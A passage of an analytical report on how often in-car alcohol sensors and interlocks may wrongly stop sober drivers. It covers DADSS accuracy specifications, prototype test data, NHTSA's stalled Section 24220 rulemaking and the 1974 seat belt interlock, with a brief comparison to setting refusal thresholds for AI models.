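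A regulator can also weigh these harms without converting them all to dollars. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, proposes that judges minimise "expected justice costs", which can include the wrongness of punishing an innocent person. A regulator could likewise give extra weight to repeated false stops of the same driver, or cap the number of false stops per driver. These changes answer much of the complaint about unequal burdens.

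The cost-ratio rule does not settle whose weights to use. Jellema cites a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one needless use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary. The typical doctor thought one failure to use them when necessary was as bad as seven needless uses. Under the rule, the patients would restrain someone only if the probability of danger exceeded 99.3%, and the doctors if it exceeded 12.5%.

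Jellema proposes working back and forth between costs and thresholds. In a hypothetical case of preventive detention for up to two years, he first assumes that leaving a dangerous person free is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. This gives a threshold of about 10%, which he rejects as far too low. He then makes the two errors nearly equal and arrives at about 50%. People using this method could adjust the costs until they support a threshold chosen in advance. But they must state their assumptions, so a critic can dispute a particular cost.

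### Rare, catastrophic harm of unknown probability

Drunk driving kills people often enough that a regulator can estimate the average harm from a missed detection and adjust the threshold after a few years of data. Regulators have no comparable record for AI models that help someone kill thousands of people.

Suppose such an attack would do $1 trillion of harm and a false refusal costs a user $1. The system should then block a request if answering it has more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to the attack. Two experts could disagree widely about that chance, and no practical test could show which of them is right. If one estimates it at one in a billion, the expected harm of answering is $1,000 and the system should block, but if the other estimates it at one in a quadrillion, the expected harm is a tenth of a cent and the system should answer.

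The chance that a missed detection leads to harm depends on whether the user means harm, whether the answer provides something they could not have found elsewhere, and whether the attack would work. All three are uncertain, and even a filter that recognised dangerous topics perfectly would not resolve them. IIHS could subtract the crashes that would have happened anyway, but AI developers have no similar data on attacks.

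If the formula assigns a large enough harm to a missed detection, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the system would block the nurse's question about foxglove along with most other toxicology questions. But the harm from a false refusal varies too. Refusing the nurse could lead to a child's death, so a developer who valued every false refusal at $1 would badly underestimate the harm in her case.

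The Neyman-Pearson approach doesn't require estimating the chance of an attack. A developer can cap false refusals at a level that users will tolerate, then catch as many dangerous requests as possible under that cap. But the remaining risk of catastrophe then depends on how well the technology can detect dangerous requests. Capping missed detections instead prioritizes limiting that risk, but the developer can check whether the system meets the cap only on dangerous requests that testers have thought of.

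Some legal systems also set what Jellema describes as a separate standard for how confident the court must be in its estimate of future danger. This protects people from detention on weak evidence. When the potential harm is catastrophic, however, doubt about a low estimate can be a reason to block, since an attack, unlike a mistaken refusal, cannot be reversed. Without a limit, this argument would justify blocking any request for which someone can imagine a disaster. A developer can limit it by applying the lowest thresholds only to a few subjects, such as work with dangerous viruses, but researchers in those fields would then face most of the false refusals.

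## The accuracy specification for in-car alcohol sensors

The DADSS engineers had to decide how accurate their sensor should be long before anyone had estimated the cost of a false stop. *Development of the Subsystem Performance Specifications* (Biondo, Zaouk and Sundararajan, 2017) explains how they did it. They began with what customers would want: a car that lets them drive if they are under the limit, stops them if they are over it, gives consistent readings and starts quickly. They turned the first three into limits on measurement error and the last into a limit on time.

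### From police breath testers to 0.0003

Biondo and colleagues divided drivers into three groups by alcohol concentration. In their scheme, the car should never inconvenience anyone below 0.05, could ask a driver between 0.05 and 0.08 to repeat the test, and should stop everyone at 0.08 or above.

They then checked whether the breath testers that police use for evidence would be good enough. The requirements for those devices allow a systematic error of 0.005, which is how far the average reading may be from the true value, and a standard deviation of 0.0042. To cover practically every reading, the engineers added six standard deviations to the systematic error:

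0.005 + 6 × 0.0042 = 0.0302

With a threshold of 0.08 and a margin of error of 0.0302, a sensor could stop a driver whose alcohol concentration is 0.0498 and allow one at 0.1102. Lowering the threshold to 0.0498 would catch everyone at 0.08, but the car could then stop someone at about 0.02. The engineers rejected both options and reduced both kinds of error to 0.0003, which shrinks the margin to 0.0021.

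| Systematic error | Standard deviation | Threshold | Lowest BAC the car might stop | Highest BAC it might allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0042 | 0.08 | 0.0498 | 0.1102 |
| 0.005 | 0.0042 | 0.0498 | 0.0196 | 0.08 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.0779 | 0.0821 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0779 | 0.0758 | 0.08 |

The last row became the specification. Biondo and colleagues give its lower edge as 0.0749 instead of 0.0758 because they rounded the threshold down to 0.077 before subtracting the margin.

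The 0.0003 error limit applies only at 0.08. The specification allows errors of 0.0007 at 0.06 and 0.001 at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12, where a small error would not change the decision. These tolerances suit a legal limit of 0.08 but not Utah's limit of 0.05. If the allowed error at 0.05 were between 0.0007 and 0.001, the same method would give a margin of 0.005 to 0.007, two to three times as wide as at 0.08.

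The sensor must also give a reading within 325 milliseconds. The engineers chose this limit because a car's immobiliser takes that long to recognise the key, and they reasoned that drivers do not notice the delay. Existing breath testers could take 30 seconds or more.

### Six sigma as a manufacturing convention

The engineers chose six standard deviations because the car industry accepts "six sigma" as its standard of reliability. Manufacturers use the term for a process that produces at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The calculation leaves out the harm of stopping a sober driver or missing a drunk one, so it cannot show that six is better than four or eight.

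Six sigma can refer to different error rates. The rate is 3.4 per million if the process drifts by one and a half standard deviations over time. Without drift, about two readings per billion would fall more than six standard deviations from the average. Biondo and colleagues quote the first rate but use the second to estimate how many drivers would have to repeat the test. For 109 million trips a year by drivers between 0.05 and 0.08, they estimate 0.2 retests a year. At 3.4 per million, there would be about 370.

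Neither number includes the lawful drivers who would be flagged because the threshold was deliberately lowered. If the 109 million trips were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.08, about 7.6 million would be above 0.0779, and a sensor that met the specification would flag nearly all of them. With the threshold at 0.08, the same sensor would flag only about 435,000 lawful trips. The roughly 7 million additional retests would serve only to stop drivers between 0.08 and 0.0821, who are hardly more dangerous than drivers at 0.079. An engineer weighing the tradeoff would have asked whether stopping those drivers justified the additional retests.

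### Why laboratories test with gas

Allen and colleagues expect policymakers to set requirements for a sensor's accuracy and precision, which a laboratory can measure, and to calculate the population rates from them, because checking a direct cap on the false refusal rate would take a very large trial. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor wrongly stops fewer than one lawful drive in a million, testers would need about three million lawful drives without a false refusal. The result would also depend on how many of those drivers were near the limit.

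Laboratory tests of the sensors require a substitute for human breath. *A Vehicle Safety Technology Approach to Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (Zaouk, Willis and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that mixes alcohol vapour with other gases at the temperature, humidity and pressure of breath. It measures the alcohol continuously and corrects the mixture. The samples must vary less than the sensor's readings are allowed to, and NHTSA's progress report for 2018 gives a target of 0.000075, a quarter of the sensor's allowance. The agency has since built its own prototype device that imitates a drunk person's exhalation.

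Gas tests, however, leave out differences between people, such as their blood-to-breath alcohol ratios. At 0.08, a driver with a ratio of 2,092 instead of the assumed 2,100 would cause an error of 0.0003, which is the sensor's whole systematic allowance. Real ratios vary far more than that, so a sensor could pass the laboratory test and still misjudge many drivers' blood alcohol.

### How the third-generation prototype performed

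The third-generation prototype has a sensitivity of 91.6% and a specificity of 99.93% at a threshold of 0.08. Its developers, however, designed it for company fleets that forbid drinking, with a threshold of 0.02. It has no mouthpiece, but the driver must blow towards it from less than 40 centimetres away.

Zaouk and colleagues describe road tests of in-car alcohol sensors. Volunteers stayed sober or drank a measured dose of alcohol over about ten minutes, then sat in cars fitted with four prototype sensors and a conventional breath tester. Researchers chose routes in New England with varied temperatures, humidity and altitude. An assistant told the volunteers when to blow, about every four minutes for up to eight hours. At the time of the paper, 17 people had provided 16,179 sensor samples, with breath alcohol between zero and 0.12. Only five had taken the highest dose and then been tested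 in a moving car.

Volunteers in such a trial are far more likely than ordinary drivers to have been drinking, so Allen and colleagues weighted the results to match US drives. Almost 98% of those drives are sober, so the specificity depends heavily on sober samples. A false refusal rate of 0.07% would be only about 11 errors in 16,000 samples, and a few more could change the rate noticeably. Repeated samples from the same 17 people are also weaker evidence about the population than single samples from thousands of people would be.

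The prototype seems much less precise than the specification requires. If random scatter caused all its false refusals, and drives were spread evenly within each alcohol group, a specificity of 99.93% would imply a standard deviation of about 0.016. That is roughly 50 times the specified 0.0003 and almost four times the 0.0042 allowed for police testers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the specification covers only the sensor, while the road test results also reflect differences in how people blow.

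In a newer study, Pirooz and colleagues gave alcohol to 70 volunteers between 2015 and 2023, drew blood continuously through a catheter, and paired each breath reading with a blood sample taken within three minutes. The correlation across 9,163 pairs was 0.89, but a sensor that always read 20% too high could still have a perfect correlation. These sensors did read too high on average. By the study's equation, a reading of 0.080 corresponded to a blood level of about 0.074, which is lawful. The researchers later corrected for this when plotting the results over time. Only 7% of the pairs came from version 3.3, the final version of the third-generation prototype, and the rest came from earlier versions.

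### The passive sensor due in 2026

The fourth generation is the first meant to work passively in ordinary cars. DADSS expects to finish it by the end of 2026 and to begin licensing the design in early 2027. A large parts supplier concluded in early 2026 that the design was on a credible path to mass production, but validation testing was still under way when the programme posted its update, which gives no error rates.

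Passive sensing makes the specification harder to meet because the breath is diluted before it reaches the sensor. Pirooz and colleagues list the new sensor's resolution as 0.3 micrograms of alcohol per litre of air, compared with 0.7 for version 3.3. In undiluted breath, 0.3 micrograms corresponds to a BAC of about 0.00006, well within the 0.0003 allowance. Correcting for a tenfold dilution raises the uncertainty to about 0.0006. Averaging five independent readings would reduce the uncertainty to below 0.0003. But if the new sensor takes five readings a second, as the tested ones do, those readings would take close to a second, about three times the permitted 325 milliseconds. Pirooz and colleagues give the processing time as "a matter of seconds".

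### Who is falsely refused if errors are random

If errors are random, nearly all false refusals fall on drivers between 0.05 and 0.08, and the table below shows how unevenly they fall within that group. The table is a new calculation based on Allen and colleagues' example sensor, which wrongly stops 10% of drivers at 0.07. With the threshold at 0.08, that implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.0078. The calculation also uses their estimate of how many drivers are in each alcohol group, with drives spread evenly within each group.

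| True BAC | Drives per million | False refusals per million drives | Share of these drives blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 978,900 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Above zero to 0.05 | 12,500 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 1,033 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.06 to 0.07 | 1,033 | 37 | 4% |
| 0.07 to 0.08 | 1,033 | 283 | 27% |

Drivers between 0.07 and 0.08 make about one drive in 1,000 but receive 88% of the false refusals. Many people would feel little sympathy for a driver stopped at 0.078, and stopping that driver may even improve safety. A regulator could accept many more false refusals if they all fell on drivers like this than if they fell on people who had drunk nothing.

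The pattern depends on random scatter being the main source of error, rather than broken devices or interfering substances. Allen and colleagues report that the sensitivity and specificity measured in natural settings match the model's predictions, which suggests that other errors are rare. But even rare errors could change who is refused. A fault that affected one sober drive in 3,000 would add 326 false refusals per million drives, all for drivers with no alcohol in their blood, and double the total in the table.

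### Mouthwash, hand sanitiser, passengers and broken sensors

Mouthwash has already caused such errors on the road. In *Assessing System Implementation Readiness of the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety*, Fournier, Zaouk and colleagues report on four airport cars in Virginia with an earlier prototype, version 3.1, and a police-grade tester for comparison. Over about five months and 40,000 miles, 19 professional drivers gave samples before, during and after their shifts. The police-grade tester read 0.02 or higher four times, and the researchers attributed all four readings to mouthwash because repeat readings fell below 0.02 within 20 minutes. The tester had correctly detected alcohol, but in the driver's mouth rather than the blood. An immediate second breath would not reliably fix this, since the alcohol would still be there.

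The prototypes in the same cars did much worse. A quarter of their readings were 0.02 or higher, although the researchers assumed that all the drivers were sober. Most of these errors came from highly diluted breath, and discarding those samples reduced the share to 1.8%. Far fewer of the readings would have reached 0.08, so neither figure is a false refusal rate for ordinary cars.

The DADSS specification requires sensors to work despite many interfering substances. A breath sensor must stay accurate in the presence of perfume, aftershave, tobacco smoke, mouthwash and bad breath containing ketones, which people with uncontrolled diabetes may exhale. Specified amounts of acetone, methanol and other vapours in the air must not push its reading above the threshold. A touch sensor must work with hand cleaner, sun lotion, fuel, paint or food on the skin.

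Hand sanitiser may be the hardest of these for people who use it all day. If the man coming off his night shift works in a hospital, he may get into the car with alcohol still evaporating from his hands. Zaouk and colleagues list trials in which volunteers blew across sanitised hands, waved them near the sensor, or used mouth spray and medical alcohol pads. The paper gives the number of samples but not the error rates.

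Passengers who have been drinking could cause the car to block a sober designated driver. *Preliminary Human Testing Results* (Lukas, Zaouk and colleagues, 2017) names such passengers as a possible source of bias. Measuring carbon dioxide helps the sensor distinguish breath from a spilled drink, but a passenger's breath contains carbon dioxide too. If half the breath reaching the sensor came from a sober driver and half from a passenger at 0.16, the combined reading would be 0.08, and the car would block the driver. The directed breaths in the Virginia trial did little to test this, because drivers gave them when no passengers were in the car.

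To limit the number of broken sensors, the specification requires a life of 15 years or 187,500 miles and, for most of the environmental tests, 23 samples that all pass. A design in which one unit in ten failed would still have about a 9% chance of passing one such test. The specification also requires the measured functions to stay well inside their limits, which should reveal some weak designs that a simple pass-or-fail test would miss. In their laboratory study, Pirooz and colleagues excluded sensors that appeared to have been damaged in transport. That is reasonable when studying how well the method works, but it leaves out failures that drivers could face.

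The touch sensor uses longer infrared wavelengths because skin pigment hardly affects them. Lukas and colleagues explain that pigment strongly affects shorter wavelengths and could cause differences between ethnic groups. DADSS suspended work on the touch sensor in April 2025 because of funding delays, leaving the breath sensor as the programme's only active design.

### Cameras that look for impairment

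The 2021 law also lets carmakers monitor how a person drives instead of measuring alcohol. These systems track the driver's eyes and face with a camera, and often use steering and lane position data too. Many new cars already have the hardware. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, says a software update could add impairment detection for as little as a few dollars per car, while a DADSS breath sensor would cost $150 or more.

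Most existing systems were built mainly to detect drowsiness, inattention and sudden sickness, according to NHTSA's February 2026 report. By then, the agency had identified only one announced effort to bring camera-based alcohol detection into production cars. In its January 2024 notice, NHTSA listed avoiding false positives and telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart as unsolved problems.

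A camera has no equivalent of the 0.0003 specification because it does not measure alcohol. Whether it has made an error depends on what the rule forbids. If it stops a driver coming off a night shift who is so tired that his eyes keep closing, that is a false refusal under a rule against driving with a blood alcohol concentration above 0.08, but it may be correct under a rule against driving while impaired.

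Illness, age or disability can give a safe driver a drooping eyelid, a tremor or involuntary eye movements. A camera could mistake these for signs of drunkenness on every trip. Comparing drivers with their own normal behaviour might prevent some of these errors, but it would help less when a condition comes and goes or the car is borrowed.

Current tests may not show how often these sensors block sober drivers. *Development and Verification of a Testing Methodology for Driver Alcohol Intoxication Detection* (Jackson, Deiana and Periago, 2026) describes trials at a Spanish proving ground and in driving simulators. Each volunteer drives sober and after drinking while instruments record eye movements, heart rate, breathing and steering. The researchers were still analysing the results when they published in September 2026.

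For safety, Jackson and colleagues exclude people with medical conditions or medicines that do not mix with alcohol. They also exclude people who never drink. These exclusions make sense when volunteers have to drink, but measuring false refusals requires only sober driving, so researchers could also test older, ill and disabled drivers and people who never drink.

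## Why the US road safety regulator has not set a number

In 2021, Congress ordered a standard for these sensors but left NHTSA to decide how often a car could stop a driver by mistake. NHTSA had still not decided in February 2026, more than a year after the deadline for a final rule.

### What Section 24220 requires

The order is Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, and it covers new passenger vehicles that carry up to 12 people. NHTSA set out the order's terms in the January 2024 notice that began the rulemaking. A rule could require technology that can "passively and accurately" detect whether a driver's BAC is at or above 0.08, technology that passively monitors how a person drives and accurately identifies whether the driver "may be impaired", or both. After a positive result, the car must "prevent or limit" driving.

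The law limits errors only with the word "accurately", which it does not define numerically. A sensor that wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000 might or might not count as accurate. The second option is even vaguer, because almost any tired driver "may be impaired".

The deadline for a final rule was November 15, 2024. The law allows up to three more years if a standard cannot yet meet the requirements of the Safety Act, the 1966 law that governs US vehicle standards. NHTSA must explain the delay to Congress every year until it issues a rule. If it has not issued one after ten years, it must also recommend what Congress could do to help.

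### The Safety Act's three tests

The Safety Act requires a standard to be objective, to be practicable and to meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and false refusals are relevant to all three requirements.

A standard is objective if a carmaker can know for certain, when it certifies a car, whether the car will pass NHTSA's test. A limit on the national false refusal rate would not be objective, because that rate depends on the mix of drivers. NHTSA therefore needs a repeatable laboratory test, and courts can reject a poor one. In 1972 a federal appeals court found an earlier standard's test invalid because of its crash dummies. Chief Judge Wright recounted in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979) that the dummies were not uniform enough and lacked several characteristics of the human body. A carmaker could make the same complaint about a machine that imitates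 a drunk person's breath.

A standard is practicable if carmakers can meet it at a bearable cost and drivers will accept it. The technology need not be ready when NHTSA issues the standard. But the agency reads the case law as a warning against standards with many known technical problems and no agreement on how to solve them.

To meet the need for safety, a standard has to prevent deaths and injuries in practice. A disabled sensor prevents none, and federal law does not stop owners from disabling theirs. NHTSA has to balance benefits against costs, with safety as the most important factor, so it can accept some false refusals but has to justify how many.

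### The 1974 seat belt interlock

Drivers' acceptance became part of the law because of the seat belt interlock, an earlier device that kept ordinary cars from starting until belts were fastened. According to *Safety Sells*, IIHS's history of airbag regulation, NHTSA rejected interlocks in 1970 as inconvenient and possibly unsafe. Ford was then developing one and questioning whether airbags were better than belts. A congressman later said that the interlock rule came from the White House, after President Nixon met Henry Ford in 1971.

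From August 1973, carmakers had to fit either automatic protection, such as airbags, or front belts with an interlock. The interlock kept the car from starting until the people in the outer front seats had fastened their belts. Four carmakers asked NHTSA to drop the requirement because they feared unreliable devices would anger buyers. NHTSA called this speculative and said quality control was the carmakers' job.

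The interlock increased belt use. IIHS observed city drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock and in earlier cars with only a buzzer and a warning light.

| | Lap and shoulder belts | Lap belt only | No belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cars, buzzer and light (2,246 drivers) | 8% | 19% | 73% |
| 1974 cars, interlock (606 drivers) | 44% | 9% | 47% |

Nearly half the drivers in the interlock cars wore no belt, although the device was meant to prevent this. Many owners had disabled it, often with a mechanic's help. Others may have fooled it. According to Robertson, in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, the systems checked whether belts were "extended or latched", so a driver could latch a belt and sit on it.

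The gain did not last. Robertson found that about two-thirds of drivers in 1974 and 1975 cars later wore no belt, compared with more than three-quarters in older cars. A later government survey, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 cars, 24.2% in 1975 cars and 21.1% in 1976 cars. The agency credited the interlock for the higher figures in the first two model years.

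The backlash began as soon as the cars went on sale. By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that over 98% were opposed. Newspapers and broadcasters reported malfunctions. In August 1974 Representative Louis Wyman proposed banning the requirement, and the House of Representatives agreed by 339 votes to 49 after a debate about stranded motorists and individual freedom. The Senate backed a similar ban by 64 to 21. President Ford signed the final version on October 28, which gave the Department of Transportation 120 days to end the requirement.

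The same law made airbags harder to require. The department now had to hold public hearings on any rule that called for something other than seat belts, and Congress could then reject the rule within 60 days. *Safety Sells* concludes that the reaction to interlocks overshadowed airbag regulation for the next ten years.

Some of the anger came from false refusals, when a faulty interlock stopped a driver who had fastened the belt, and the rest came from correct refusals of people who did not want to wear one. Nobody appears to have measured the two separately, so it is unclear whether a more reliable interlock would have survived. The interlock also required every driver to fasten the belt before every start, whereas a passive alcohol sensor would require nothing of sober drivers unless it wrongly blocked them.

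### How the courts treated public acceptance

In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman concluded that airbags and automatic belts worked, but he feared another revolt, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars instead of requiring them. His successor, Brock Adams, reopened the question four months later and ordered automatic protection in all new cars, starting with larger cars in the 1982 model year. Adams argued that people had hated the interlock because it made them do something, whereas airbags and automatic belts would not.

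The Pacific Legal Foundation challenged the order in court, arguing in part that Adams had ignored public reaction. Adams had written that public acceptance was not one of the legal criteria. Wright disagreed, writing that a standard is not practicable unless the agency knows that "motorists will avail themselves of the safety system". He gave the interlock as an example of a standard that failed. But the court upheld the order because Adams had explained why he expected little resistance.

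NHTSA therefore has to consider how drivers will react to false refusals, but the court did not require proof that drivers will accept them. It let Adams rely on a reasoned judgement that contradicted his predecessor's. His argument would help NHTSA defend a passive alcohol sensor only if the sensor rarely made mistakes, because a wrongly stopped driver has to wait, repeat the test or find another way home.

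The court also accepted a number for a different kind of false positive, an airbag that inflates for no reason. The department estimated that a person had a one in 200 chance, over a lifetime, of being in a car when this happened. Wright found that the Secretary had not abused his discretion in weighing such dangers against the benefits. For someone who makes 890 trips a year for 50 years, the same lifetime chance of a false refusal would mean a rate of about one in 8.9 million trips. The DADSS prototype's calculated rate is some 6,000 times higher. A regulator could reasonably allow many more false refusals than needless inflations, because an airbag that inflates on the motorway is far more dangerous than a car that stays parked. But the comparison shows how rarely the department expected the airbags it was defending in the 1970s to inflate needlessly.

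The rule survived a court challenge, but in 1981 a new Secretary postponed it for a year and asked for comments on whether to rescind it, according to a later Justice Department account.

### What NHTSA asked in 2024

NHTSA raised false refusals most directly in question 1.16 of the January 2024 notice. It asked whether society would accept some false positives that inconvenience sober drivers in return for catching drunk ones, and what rate would place "too great a burden on unimpaired drivers". The question appears in the part on systems that monitor driving. For alcohol sensors, NHTSA asked what precision and accuracy to require, and whether to tighten the requirement over time.

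The agency also suggested starting with drivers at 0.15 or higher and moving to 0.08 once sensors improve. Starting at 0.15 would nearly eliminate false refusals caused by random scatter in the readings. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.016, roughly what the DADSS prototype's results imply, a driver at 0.07 would fail about 27% of the time at a threshold of 0.08. At a threshold of 0.15, the same driver would fail about once in 3.5 million attempts, assuming the readings still follow a bell curve that far from the average. The first phase would still target the drivers involved in about two-thirds of drunk-driving deaths.

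With a threshold of 0.15, a driver at 0.12 could start the car and might conclude from this that it was safe to drive. That threshold also falls short of Section 24220, and the agency described the second phase as necessary to comply with the law.

Another suggestion was to have a very sensitive alcohol sensor, set at 0.02 or lower, switch on a camera system to look for impairment. The car would act only if both gave a positive result. If each wrongly flagged 1% of sober drivers and their errors were independent, together they would stop only 0.01%. But if each caught 90% of drunk drivers, together they would catch only 81%. The errors also might not be independent. A hospital worker coming off a night shift might set off the sensor with the sanitiser on his hands and the camera with eyes that keep closing.

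As evidence of public support, NHTSA cited a survey by Johns Hopkins University researchers. About 63% of respondents supported the 2021 law, and 65% agreed that all new cars should have a sensor to stop people over the limit from driving. That statement only describes the sensor stopping drivers who are over the limit, so agreement with it reveals little about how often people would tolerate a sensor that wrongly stopped them.

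### What the commenters said

By December 2024 NHTSA was evaluating more than 18,000 comments, although its 2026 report counts just over 3,000 unique ones. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), wanted "a high degree of specificity and sensitivity" from any technology that can restrict a driver, and said that sensors that good do not exist. The group pointed out that people who have not been drinking make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate even an occasional false positive. It asked for more research into what drivers would accept, and for a rule that deals with alcohol before other kinds of impairment.

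Carmakers would have to install the technology and answer the complaints, so they have a reason to prefer strict accuracy requirements and a late deadline. But they are right that nearly all the drivers who could be falsely refused gain nothing from being tested themselves. These drivers benefit from having the technology in other people's cars.

The Alliance also noted that a car might need to detect persistent signs of impairment before it takes strong action, which may be possible only once it is moving. Waiting would reduce false refusals but let some drunk drivers onto the road. A mistake would also then slow the car in traffic instead of preventing it from starting. The Alliance asked whether NHTSA's own defects office might treat a car that stops in its lane as defective.

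Safety groups put more weight on the deaths the technology could prevent. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology* argues that the technology could greatly reduce, and perhaps eliminate, drunk driving. The campaign group MADD wanted a flexible rule that would allow several kinds of technology. These arguments bear only indirectly on question 1.16, because someone still has to decide how many false refusals to accept for each life saved.

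The civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and EPIC focused on data privacy in their *Comments on Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). They did not object to a car that blocks an impaired driver, provided the driver faces no other consequence, but they wanted the system to store as little data as possible and to make it technically impossible for data to leave the car. They warned that without such protection, owners would widely disable or tamper with the systems.

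A false refusal can do more harm if the alcohol reading leaves the car. A sober driver who is refused loses a trip, but if the reading reaches an insurer or the police, the driver may also have to disprove a record of trying to drive drunk. A regulator could therefore tolerate a higher false refusal rate in a system that keeps its data private.

Privacy concerns also make the rate harder to measure. ACLU, EFF and EPIC agreed that it is important to test accuracy, including whether it differs by race, gender or disability, but said this did not justify sending data out of the car. Without that data, NHTSA would have to learn about false refusals from sources such as complaints, surveys or volunteers who agree to share their readings. Complaints would miss people who waited and tried again.

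### The February 2026 report

In a February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA said that detection technology still has an error rate that would be "unacceptably high" for readings near the legal limit. The agency had not made a final decision on how accurate the technology must be. Calling a rate unacceptable implies some idea of an acceptable one, but the report does not give it.

The closest figure to a benchmark is the 99.9% accuracy that the regulator used to estimate annual errors in its 2026 report. Autoblog's *NHTSA's proposal to require anti-drunk-driving tech is up for public comment* (2023) had already quoted Ann Carlson, then the agency's acting head, as saying that 99.9% accuracy could mean "a million false positives", some affecting people trying to reach a hospital. Her figure was a daily one, based on nearly a billion journeys a day, whereas the 2026 report gives an annual range.

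NHTSA added that it knew of no technology claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9% accuracy. Yet if 0.55% of drives are over the limit, the error rates that Allen and colleagues calculated for the DADSS prototype imply an overall accuracy of about 99.88%. The prototype needs a directed breath, so it is not passive and would not satisfy the law, and NHTSA said that nobody had independently verified such performance. But at least for sensors of this kind, the gap to 99.9% is smaller than Congress might conclude from the report.

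The testing equipment is unfinished too. NHTSA has not yet validated its artificial-breath device and is still exploring one for touch sensors. It plans to write test procedures only after validating both. The procedures must account for the effects of the vehicle, but no production car has an alcohol sensor of this kind to test. Carmakers have little reason to install one before they know what test it must pass.

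These are good reasons not to issue a final rule, but they do not fully explain the lack of even a provisional target. The number of false refusals worth accepting to prevent a death depends on the harm each refusal does, not on whether a sensor is ready. With a published target, engineers would know when to stop improving the sensor, and the public would have something to dispute. But if NHTSA chose a number before anyone had studied drivers' reactions, it would be easy to attack in court and hard to relax later without seeming to lower the standard.

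The report gives no date for a proposed rule. It lists technology readiness, test procedures, consumer acceptance, cybersecurity and privacy as matters to resolve first.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The law does not currently require carmakers to install anything in 2027 models, because there is no final standard. Opponents often say that the law puts a "kill switch" in every new car. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responds to many social media posts about kill switches and surveillance cameras in that year's models.

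The term "kill switch" is partly fair, because Section 24220 does call for technology that can keep a car from moving when its driver wants to drive. But the term also suggests that the police or the government could turn the car off remotely, which the law's definition of the technology does not include. The system would rely on the car's own sensors. ACLU, EFF and EPIC argue that a self-contained system would not really be an "arm of the state", which is one reason they want NHTSA to require that data stay in the car.

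In its 2024 notice, NHTSA blamed part of the opposition on misinformation and on a belief that people have a right to drive drunk, and it does not regard every such objection as a legitimate obstacle to a standard. But a driver can object to false refusals without wanting to drive drunk or believing anything untrue about the law. If the agency treated all resistance as misinformation, it could miss this complaint, which matters most under the Safety Act.

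### Delay or a failed launch

Supporters of the mandate argue that delay leads to preventable deaths. In a September 2025 letter, Representative Debbie Dingell and Senator Ben Ray Luján asked NHTSA's new head for a timetable and complained that the agency's first annual report had left out the timeline the law requires (Office of Debbie Dingell, 2025). They cited IIHS's estimate that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year.

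A one-year delay would push the whole rise in lives saved back by a year. Because only new cars would have the sensors, the additional deaths would add up to IIHS's figure of 10,000 only once nearly every car had one. This assumes that the sensors are ready at the earlier date, which they were not in 2024.

The case for waiting is based on what happened after 1974. Suppose a launch with too many false refusals led Congress to ban the sensors, and a lasting mandate began ten years after that launch. Launching one year early would then add a year of the mandate if it succeeded and lose nine if it failed. If a launch a year later were certain to succeed, the early launch would save lives on average only if its chance of failure were below 10%. If the later launch could also fail, the acceptable chance of failure for the early one would be somewhat higher.

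Nobody has good evidence about that chance. The seat belt interlock is a single case, and it annoyed both belted and unbelted drivers. But the false refusal rate is one of the few influences on that chance that NHTSA can control, which is a strong reason to learn what drivers will tolerate before the first cars required to have the system go on sale.

Voluntary adoption could provide some of that evidence, much as Coleman hoped his demonstration would. NHTSA is considering adding information about these systems to its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers. IIHS plans to add features that address impaired driving to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. Early buyers would probably be more patient than the average driver, so if even they disabled the sensors, a mandate with the same false refusal rate would probably fail.

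## What ignition interlocks on convicted drivers show

Ignition interlocks have blocked drunk-driving offenders for decades, so they offer the best evidence of what happens when a safety system prevents a driver from starting a car. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) puts the number in use in the United States at more than 300,000.

### How a court-ordered interlock works

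An interlock's handset usually contains a fuel cell, which measures the alcohol in the driver's breath. After a reading at or above the set point, usually 0.02, the device locks for a few minutes. If the engine stalls, the driver has three minutes to restart it without a new test.

A failed retest while the engine is running triggers an alert and an entry in the data log, and some states require the horn to sound. NHTSA once said drivers should pull over for these retests, but a manufacturer replied that 99% of them happen while the car is moving.

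The user must also take the car to a service centre, typically every 30 days, where a technician checks the calibration and downloads the log. Under NHTSA's model specifications, a driver who misses the appointment gets a seven-day countdown, after which the car will not start even if the driver is sober.

Some features that prevent cheating also stop sober people. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes devices that require the driver to hum while blowing, which a helper can't do without training. NHTSA's specifications also require an interlock to reject an alcohol-free one-litre breath because the sample is too small. NHTSA lowered the standard test sample from 1.5 litres to 1.2 so that more people with small or damaged lungs could use the devices.

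### NHTSA's error limits

The 2013 specifications test an interlock with artificial breath at three alcohol concentrations. The set point during the tests is 0.02.

| Alcohol concentration of the sample | Trials | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 20 | The car must start every time |
| 0.008 | 20 | The car may refuse to start once |
| 0.032 | 20 | The car may start once |

These limits are stricter than those in the 1992 version, which required 90% correct results at the upper two concentrations. Oklahoma and Wisconsin wanted no failures at any level. One manufacturer answered that going from 95% to 100% would add cost without practical benefit.

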